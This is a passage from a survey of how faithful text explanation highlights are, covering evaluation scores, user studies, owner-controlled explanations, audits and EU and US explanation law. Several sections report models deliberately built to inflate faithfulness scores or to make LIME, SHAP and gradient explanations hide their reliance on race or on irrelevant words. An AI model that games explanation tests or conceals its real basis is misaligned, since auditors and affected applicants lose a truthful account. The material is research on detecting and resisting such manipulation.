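*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test is also biased towards blurry maps. Another measure, EVAL-X, avoids repeated retraining by training one separate model on randomly masked texts and using it to judge highlights. However, Hsia and colleagues obtained optimal EVAL-X scores with highlights that only encoded the predicted label in the choice of words. The selector in a select-then-predict model can encode the label in the same way.

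### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R)-\text{sufficiency}(R)=f(R)-f(x\setminus R)$$

When the two measures are combined, the score for the full text cancels out, even though the highlight is supposed to explain that score. The combined result therefore depends only on how the model scores fragments of the text.

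Hsia and colleagues took advantage of this. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a full text, a highlight on its own, or a text with its highlight removed. Full texts went to the original model as usual. For a highlight on its own, their program reported complete confidence in the predicted label, and for a text without its highlight it reported none. The predictions and highlights for ordinary texts stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose dramatically:

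| Highlighting method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

After this change, random highlights scored higher than any real method had before. Sufficiency improved less because it had less room to improve. On film reviews, the original model was already 86% confident on average when it received only the highlighted words.

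The experiment shows that two models can behave alike on ordinary texts, with the same highlights, and still get very different scores. It does not show that published scores are inflated, because nobody would build such a program by accident. But ordinary training leaves a model's behaviour on fragments largely uncontrolled, so smaller differences of this kind could arise without any intention to cheat.

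### Comparing scores across models

A model's structure can affect the scores even when the explanations are perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models that add up weights for four yes/no features. When all four features are present, each feature's contribution is exactly its weight.

| Weights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
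| 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

These scores are averages over successive deletions. For comprehensiveness, the most important feature is deleted first, so the total fall in the first model's output is 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which averages 0.75. For sufficiency, the least important feature is deleted first. The second model scores better on both measures only because it relies mainly on one feature.

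Interactions between features also affect the highest possible comprehensiveness. The best deletion order scores 0.6 if the model needs only one feature from each of two pairs, and 0.925 if it needs both features in each pair.

Trained language models differ just as widely. On short reviews from the website Yelp, the highest achievable score was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the average score A by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can produce:

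$$A_{\text{norm}}=\frac{A-A_{\min}}{A_{\max}-A_{\min}}$$

Both linear models then get a perfect comprehensiveness of 1. Across five datasets, rescaling often changed which models appeared to have more faithful explanations. On one news dataset, the rank correlation between the old and new model rankings was only 0.25 for comprehensiveness. The ranking of explanation methods within a model changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.81. The team found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared unscaled scores across models, and suggests that those studies' conclusions may need re-evaluation.

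Finding the limits exactly requires trying every order of deletion, which is practical only for very short texts. An approximate search took about a minute for a 100-word text and ten minutes for the longest texts that BERT accepts. The news dataset required a search 200 times as wide as those for the other datasets. Rescaling also does not solve the main problem, because the limits come from the model's responses to fragments.

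### Comparing highlights with random words

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the highlights when a model processes a new kind of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT classifiers on one type of review and tested them on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful on the new types, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency often improved. The comprehensiveness scores below are for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews and use a version of the measure scaled from 0 to 1. DeepLift compares the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a baseline input.

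| Test texts | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Full film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's scores are higher on the film reviews, but its advantage over random words is the same for all three kinds of text. The classifier apparently became more sensitive to any deletion, and the highlights did not become more accurate.

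Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar texts only if it does better than random highlights. Several methods failed this test. For a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention weights. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients beat random words on both measures in every combination of training and test data. This result is useful support for that method, but random words are a low standard and the comparison still relies on fragments.

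### Highlights that a language model chooses when asked

Researchers can also ask an instruction-following language model which words mattered to its answer. This takes no calculation on the model's internals, but the model may produce a convincing list that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared such lists with attribution highlights from the same models. They masked the chosen words and counted how often the prediction changed.

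They found a problem with the test before they could compare the highlights. On two of three datasets, masking every word in the input changed fewer than 2% of the predictions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The models performed poorly on these tasks and kept giving the same label, so no highlight could have done well. The team therefore trained the models further on each task. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related, the share of predictions that changed was then:

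| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model when asked | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Attention | 44% | 31% | 30% |
| Gradient | 50% | 47% | 45% |
| Gradient times input | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Random | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Marked by people | 50% | 50% | 51% |

Two of the models chose words that mattered less than random ones. On all three datasets, the words chosen by the best attribution method changed more predictions than the words the model listed itself. The results for human highlights are also notable because the people who marked the words knew nothing about the models.

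The comparison puts the models' own lists at a disadvantage. Models sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the input. Because the test never masked more words than people had marked, a list with missing or invented words could have led to fewer masked words than a random choice. The extra training also taught the models to give better labels, not better explanations. Llama-3's own highlights on e-SNLI matched human ones less well afterwards, with F1 falling from 43 to 30.

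Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested four language models, without extra training, on classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences and identifying signs of forced labour in news articles. They asked a model for highlights only when it had answered correctly, and compared its highlights with those from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

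For English film-review sentences, three of the models chose words that matched human annotators' highlights fairly well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, maximum 1) of 0.53 to 0.60. The fourth model's kappa was 0.32–0.35, and LRP's was mostly close to zero. When the researchers masked the words and measured the change in the model's confidence, human highlights, LRP and the models' own choices were about equally effective, and their ranking depended on the task and the model.

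LRP was at a disadvantage here because its highest scores often went to words in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a label, rather than to words in the review. A highlight restricted to the review would therefore leave out some of the words LRP scored highest. The models' own lists had a different problem. Without a length limit, they included about 80% of the words in film-review sentences, while people marked about 30%.

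The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different attribution methods, models and measures. Both suggest that a language model's own highlights are better evidence of what people would mark than of what the model used. Poor performance on the task can also undermine such comparisons. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares the feature importance that language models report with the models' SHAP values on financial data, but the three models averaged only 0.53 to 0.64 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance.

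*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that deletion tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves. An alternative test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports better results on this test. Explanations from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. However, these were written explanations, which can describe a rule that no set of highlighted words could express.

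### Measures that give opposite rankings

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency evaluate a set of words. Another measure, infidelity, evaluates the attribution scores themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here I is a random change to the input, φ·I is the drop in output that the scores predict for that change, and the inner brackets contain the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. For text, the change I can be the deletion of particular words, and φ·I is then the sum of their scores.

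For "not bad", occlusion gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, and Shapley values are 0.75 and −0.25. Their infidelity depends on which deletions the test includes:

| Deletions | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0 | 0.5625 |
| Both words together | 2.25 | 0 |

Occlusion exactly predicts the effect of deleting either word alone, but it predicts a drop of 2 for deleting both, when the actual drop is 0.5. Shapley values correctly predict the joint effect but neither individual effect. Yeh and colleagues prove that occlusion, Shapley values and gradients each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input, which must be extremely small for gradients. The choice of changes can therefore determine which method scores best.

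*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example where infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different explanation of the same output. The model's score is 20 when all four input features are present. Each explanation assigns every feature an attribution score, and the two highest-scoring features form its highlight. Infidelity is measured by deleting one feature at a time.

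| Attribution scores | Highlighted features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of deleting each feature. But the features it highlights, 1 and 2, together give a score of only 1, because feature 1 contributes most of its value in combination with the others. This highlight is therefore the worst of the three by sufficiency, and it is also the worst by comprehensiveness.

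Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements need not mean that any of the measures is inaccurate. A highlight does not specify its own claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on the marked words, or that those words are enough to support it. These are different claims, and one can be true when the other is false. To evaluate an explanation e, someone has to make three choices, which they write as

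$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ determines which model responses count as favourable, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number. Comprehensiveness compares the original only with the text without its highlight, and a large drop is favourable. Sufficiency compares the original only with the highlight, and a small drop is favourable. The team expresses eight existing measures in this form. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model as well as the input.

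From this, Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures share one idea of accuracy and differ only in how they make it specific. But the framework admits only measures based on the model's outputs, so the measures agree partly because of how they were selected. Programs A and B give the same output for every review, so none of the eight measures could distinguish a correct highlight for A from a correct highlight for B. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the steps of the computation disagrees about the idea of accuracy itself. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that this view is possible and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measures they examined.

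They propose justifying the three choices for each use. They try this on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to state the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with a version of Shapley values. Their method divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors, and names those with the largest shares.

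The choice of reference depends partly on the purpose of the notice, which should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it and help the applicant see where it fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a stronger profile, set at a favourable 75th percentile for each factor.

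How to treat factors that act together is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, independently. The Shapley method gives 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice listing the two largest contributors names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, an applicant relying on the notice would have no reason to check it.

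Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would fix this case but fail in another. If a lender adds a penalty when either of two factors is unfavourable, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. The regulations require lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons, but do not specify how to rank reasons that act together.

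## Studies of the people who read highlights

People may misread a highlight that describes the model accurately, or believe one that does not. A clearer display could prevent only the first mistake.

### Misreading the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied misreading in isolation by using random highlights instead of a model's. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences each, with every word coloured red at a random strength. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model. Someone who read the highlights correctly would have based these ratings only on the colour.

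Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. They were higher for words with strong positive or negative sentiment and for words in short sentences. One worker noticed that a full stop was red but gave it only a 3, unsure why it would matter.

The team repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, but a word's position in the sentence did so only in the German study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect of length using SHAP scores and Wikipedia text.

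Some of these departures from the colour may be reasonable, because people were asked what they thought had mattered. Someone who doubts that a full stop mattered may be right to discount its colour. The effect of word length is harder to defend. Longer words have larger coloured boxes, and the effect disappeared when Schuff and colleagues switched to a bar chart that gave every word the same space, though most of the other effects remained. None of the studies tested plain highlights, where every marked word has the same colour.

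### Choosing between methods that disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and then have to decide which result to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable. Instead, they checked whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

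The team turned these checks into measures. If A and B are the sets of top-k features from two methods, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts only the shared features with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. Two further measures use a set of features that the user picks. One is the rank correlation between the two methods' orderings, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

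For text, the researchers applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts news items by topic. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average number of words. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

These figures exaggerate how different the highlights would look. If one method adds a new word at the top of another's list and drops the last one, every shared word changes rank. Rank agreement is then 0, although 10 of the 11 marked words are the same. Feature agreement is the better measure for a highlight. It was 0.61 for gradients and gradient times input, so even these closely related methods would disagree on about four of the 11 words. Two random selections would score about 0.25.

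Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 25 researchers and practitioners, who compared pairs of explanations for predictions from the COMPAS data, which has seven features and no text. When the explanations disagreed, participants' main reasons for preferring one were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%), and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

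Fourteen participants had met disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven of them relied on a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, and five described no way to resolve the conflict. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 people.

Choosing the explanation that matches intuition favours plausible highlights over faithful ones. A developer who did this with the newsgroup classifier might have rejected the highlights that exposed its fault. Making the methods agree would not settle which of them to believe. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues train models to increase agreement between methods, which reduces accuracy somewhat, but they acknowledge that agreement alone does not make a model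 more interpretable.

### Predicting and changing a model's output

If people learn how a model works from highlights, they should get better at predicting its outputs. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, using a BERT classifier that tells genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 90% accuracy. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so they have few firm expectations about which words should matter.

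The 173 crowdworkers, about 25 per group, each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They first guessed the model's prediction, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in it without changing the experience described. In training, highlights appeared after the guess and updated as people typed. In the test, people saw the model's confidence but no highlights.

Some groups saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT's verdicts by giving each word a fixed weight. It matched BERT on 88% of a separate set of reviews. One of these groups also saw a list of the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each verdict.

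No explanation significantly improved the guesses, which were right 56–61% of the time with explanations and 57% without. The editing task revealed clearer differences:

| Explanation in training | Fall in confidence, training (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) | Verdicts reversed, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12% |
| LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 | 8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 | 14% |
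| Linear stand-in | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21% |
| Linear stand-in and word list | 29.9 | 23.6 | 32% |

Integrated Gradients helped people while they could see its highlights. This is some evidence that it marked words that mattered to BERT, because the edits changed BERT's output. The benefit did not last into the test. LIME had no significant effect in either phase. In the test, only the group with the word list did clearly better than the group without explanations.

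This result does not show that LIME and Integrated Gradients were unfaithful. A highlight describes one review, and what mattered there may not matter in the next, whereas people can use a list of 40 words on any review. The stand-in was the most useful explanation for this task, even though it is the kind of second model that Rudin criticises.

### Finding a fault that nobody mentioned

The newsgroup example suggests that highlights can reveal faults, but readers may not recognise a fault they aren't looking for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend image classifiers for dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Some classifiers depended on a planted cue, and the researchers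 warned only one group about possible cues.

Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
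|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. However, people with SmoothGrad rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people with no explanation rated it no lower. The heatmaps may have raised some doubt, but a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, is not a clear rejection.

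Highlights are more useful to someone who already suspects a particular visible cue. In the team's tests without participants, attribution methods marked a visible tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to mark it when the model ignored it. A developer would therefore still need to remove the tag and see whether the output changed. Even a perfectly faithful highlight cannot mark the tag if none of the inspected images contains it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc methods may help detect cues that nobody knew about.

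### Accepting wrong advice

People often use highlights to decide whether to follow a model's advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied this with 1,626 crowdworkers, who judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. For each set of 50 reviews, a RoBERTa classifier gave the right advice on 42, which made it about as accurate as people working alone.

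On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the model's advice and confidence. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted label gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over advice and confidence alone on any of the three tasks, including the logic questions, where the explanations were written arguments rather than highlights.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the predicted answer raised people's accuracy when the model's advice was right and lowered it when the advice was wrong. On book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by 5% even when the advice was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could easily spot the model's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. The model was wrong on only eight reviews in each set, so the difference could also come from the particular reviews chosen.

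Such experiments reveal little about faithfulness, because neither good decisions nor high ratings can establish that a highlight describes the model. In another comparison, some participants saw convincing phrases that a researcher had picked by hand instead of LIME's highlights. These phrases contained no information about how RoBERTa had reached its answer, yet people's decisions were about as accurate as with LIME. More people also rated the hand-picked phrases as useful, 53% against 38% on beer reviews.

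Earlier studies had reported that people were more accurate when a model gave them advice with explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, which Bansal and colleagues cite, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% accurate with a model's help. But the model alone was 87% accurate, so people would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

Highlights may also save time. Among participants who mentioned using highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster, although the study did not measure reading speed. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, reviews this and other evidence and concludes that adopting current methods may be worse than not using them. That goes further than the results here, where the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. The worry is more reasonable where wrong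 advice does much more harm than right advice does good.

### Checking the answers of language models

A study of language models did measure time. *HoT* (2025) introduces Highlighted Chain of Thought, a way of prompting a model to mark key facts in the question and in its own written reasoning. These highlights are part of the model's answer and are not post-hoc, but readers use them in much the same way. In the experiment, 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them right and half wrong:

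| Version | Average time | Students' accuracy, model right | Students' accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47 seconds | 84% | 55% |
| Without highlights | 62 seconds | 79% | 72% |

Highlights made students faster but also more inclined to accept an answer. Whether this improves their overall accuracy depends on p, the share of answers that the model gets right. The change in percentage points is

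$$5.7\,p-17.4\,(1-p)$$

which is positive when p is above about 0.75. If the model is right 90% of the time, students would average 81.5% with highlights and 78.2% without. But accepting every answer would score 90%, so the main reason to have a checker is to catch errors. With highlights, students missed 45% of the errors instead of 28%. Individual results varied widely, so these averages are rough.

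Other recent studies measure what readers prefer. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of explaining a fake-review detector, LRP highlights and text written by a language model. Their 166 participants found the written explanations easier to understand and more trustworthy. The team had designed the written explanations around interviews about how people judge reviews, which makes them plausible even if the detector uses different clues.

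In a study of *CafGa* (2025), a tool that lets people choose which stretches of text to score together, participants rated explanations with human-made groupings as the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. Longer units may also be more informative. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) put attributions into words and tested whether they helped one language model, rather than a person, predict another's answers to altered questions. Naming the most influential sentence helped more than naming individual tokens.

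*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely improve the combined accuracy of people and AI because they don't help people verify the answer. An experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) fits this account. Participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, passages found by a keyword search, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document and reached comparable quality. The explanations also sped them up, but led them to trust the AI too much and made them less accurate.

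The keyword search had no access to the model's reasoning, so the passages could not explain how the model reached its answer. They helped because people could compare them with the answer. A highlight on a source document could be useful in the same way, even if the model had relied on a different passage.

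## Highlights supplied by the model's owner

A bank that refuses a loan chooses how to explain its decision, and the applicant may use that explanation against the bank. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call this an adversarial context because the two sides have opposing interests. In a cooperative context, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone wants the most accurate explanation. Much of the technical literature assumes cooperation, although the legal debate is mostly about disputes.

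Human experts who expect to deal with the same people again have a reason to explain themselves truthfully. But an applicant refused by a bank may get only one explanation and have no way to test it, so the bank would lose little trust by making it misleading.

### What the owner can choose

An owner can influence an explanation without falsifying anything. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data. Their experiments use tables of personal data, but the owner of a text classifier can similarly choose the baseline or the length of a highlight.

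One study explained a single prediction about a person's income with four methods. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE gave its largest to the ninth. The choice of model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of test predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. An owner could defend either model on its accuracy, and an examiner would struggle to argue that the owner should have used the other.

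Reference data can change the stated reason even when the model is simple and everyone knows the formula. Suppose a lender gives one point for every $1,000 of income and four for every year in the current job, and approves scores of 50 or more. An applicant with $30,000 and two years scores 38. For a model that adds up weighted features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i-\bar b_i)$$

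where $w_i$ is the weight and $\bar b_i$ is the average in the reference group. Two reasonable groups give opposite answers:

| Reference group | Average income | Average years in job | Points lost on income | Points lost on job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants just above the pass mark | $34,000 | 4.5 | 4 | 10 |
| All applicants | $48,000 | 3 | 18 | 4 |

A lender that can choose among four methods, five settings for each and three reference groups has 60 possible explanations of every decision. If 57 of them include the applicant's postcode as a main reason, the lender can still report one of the other three. Requiring lenders to fix their procedure in advance would prevent this case-by-case selection, but a lender could still propose whichever procedure looked best overall.

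Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are to some degree incontestable, because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision. They are right about dividing credit between features, but some claims about a model are either true or false. If a lender states that a different postcode would not have changed the decision, anyone who can run the model can check. However, an applicant can rarely get such a definite claim from a list of scores, and the lender controls the model.

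### Models built to look harmless

An owner might also design the model so that its explanations mislead. Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid their reliance on race or gender. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced this result on the COMPAS data in *SHLIME*. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) built language models whose gradient highlights hid what the models relied on.

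Integrated Gradients was much harder to manipulate in the second study. In the main sentiment experiment, it gave its highest score to a particular irrelevant word in 2.8% of sentences for the altered model, compared with 2.2% for the original. Wang and colleagues explain this by implementation invariance, the property that two models with the same outputs everywhere get the same attributions. The altered models gave nearly the same outputs as the originals, so their attributions were similar.

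This explanation is incomplete, because plain gradients are also identical for two models whose outputs match exactly. The methods differ in how they respond to small mismatches in output. Suppose a model has one input t, and the altered version adds $0.01\sin(1000t)$ to its output. This changes the output by at most 0.01, but it can change the gradient by as much as 10. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient from the baseline at 0 to t, so the steep rises and falls cancel and its score also changes by at most 0.01.

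When a text has several words, this protection covers only their total score. One word's score could rise by 5 and another's fall by 5 while the outputs barely changed. In a second version of the sentiment model, Integrated Gradients ranked the irrelevant word first in 47.8% of sentences. The protection also fails if the models differ at the artificial points between the baseline and the text.

### Making explanations harder to manipulate

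LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial inputs, so its owner can change the outputs on those inputs without affecting any real decision. Sampling inputs closer to real data reduces this freedom. But Bordt and colleagues point out that the owner often supplies the data, and so can influence the explanation through the data's composition. Realistic samples also spread credit to correlated features that the model never uses, which can make the model's reliance on race look small.

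Chauhan and colleagues tried to make deception harder by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On the COMPAS data, the product resisted weaker deceptive models about as well as LIME did, and its performance declined more gradually as those models improved. The team tested it only against models designed to deceive LIME or SHAP, not the combination, and did not establish how well it explains ordinary models. Multiplication can also lose the sign of a score, since two negative numbers have a positive product. For "not bad" in the toy model, LIME with equal weights and SHAP both give "bad" a score of −0.25, but the product is about +0.06, which wrongly suggests that the word supported the positive verdict.

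Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid artificial inputs altogether. Their method needs only a record of real inputs and the model's outputs, so an auditor can use it without access to the model. It learns a function $f_j$ for each feature, such that the sum over any subset J of the features gives the best available estimate of the output C(x):

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)$$

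Here G is the estimate when no features are known, and F converts the sum to a probability where necessary. A feature is important if knowing its value changes the estimate a lot. The paper describes the method as invulnerable to the attacks that affect other explainers. The method does remove the opportunity to treat artificial inputs differently, but a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it. Rudin suspects, for example, that race predicts COMPAS's scores although COMPAS does not use it.

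Each new method also gives owners another explanation to choose from. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, age lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb and raised it according to SHAP.

### What an auditor can verify

Applicants could pool their decisions and explanations, or send them to a regulator, and look for inconsistencies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this would take. They treat an explanation of input x as a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model f within a region $R_x$ around x. Its error is the share of other people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

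$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor receives a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each, and estimates how many explanations have an error above a chosen limit. The estimate requires several people from the same region. If the smallest region covers a share λ of the population, a sample of n people includes only about nλ from that region. For a region that covers one person in a million, a sample of a million would include about one. The paper proves that the sample size needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, and that an auditor with a large enough sample can succeed.

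Regions can be far smaller than that. In the paper's example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the inner and outer spheres. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either has an error of at least one in six or covers at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is about one in 1.2 billion.

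Nobody has shown that lending data look like this. The paper argues that regions are also tiny for image explanations, but does not measure them. It accepts that rules such as anchors can be auditable for tables with few features. A more basic problem is that highlights usually come without a stated region or rule, so an auditor has to supply both before testing them. The framework does not cover SHAP. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard the test as necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation that passes could still mislead in some other way.

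They recommend giving a third-party auditor more access to the model. Bordt and colleagues reply, in effect, that such an auditor should ignore the owner's explanations. An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs can use independent data to compare its decisions for different groups directly. One who also had the source code and training data could rule out deliberate tampering and retrain the model, but still could not tell which of several reasonable explanations was correct.

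Direct testing is the better way to look for discrimination, but an auditor can use the owner's explanation to decide what to test. If a lender denies using postcodes, the auditor can change the postcode in a thousand applications and see whether the decisions change. A false denial could be grounds for a penalty. However, a highlight alone is seldom specific enough to be proved wrong.

### Legal duties to explain

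Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit assessment. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, though it may have bought the system from another company and know little about how it works. Article 86 does not prescribe a method of explanation, so it does not require highlights.

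In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act's timetable. *Article 113* now postpones the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules do not yet apply, so it is unclear whether anyone can use that right before December 2027.

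According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, so an unchanged credit model could remain exempt. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues doubt that current methods would satisfy Article 86 without further information about the model.

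In the United States, the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act first required lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, which they do in adverse action notices. Shanklin and colleagues describe the current rules, whose official interpretation requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids lenders to leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

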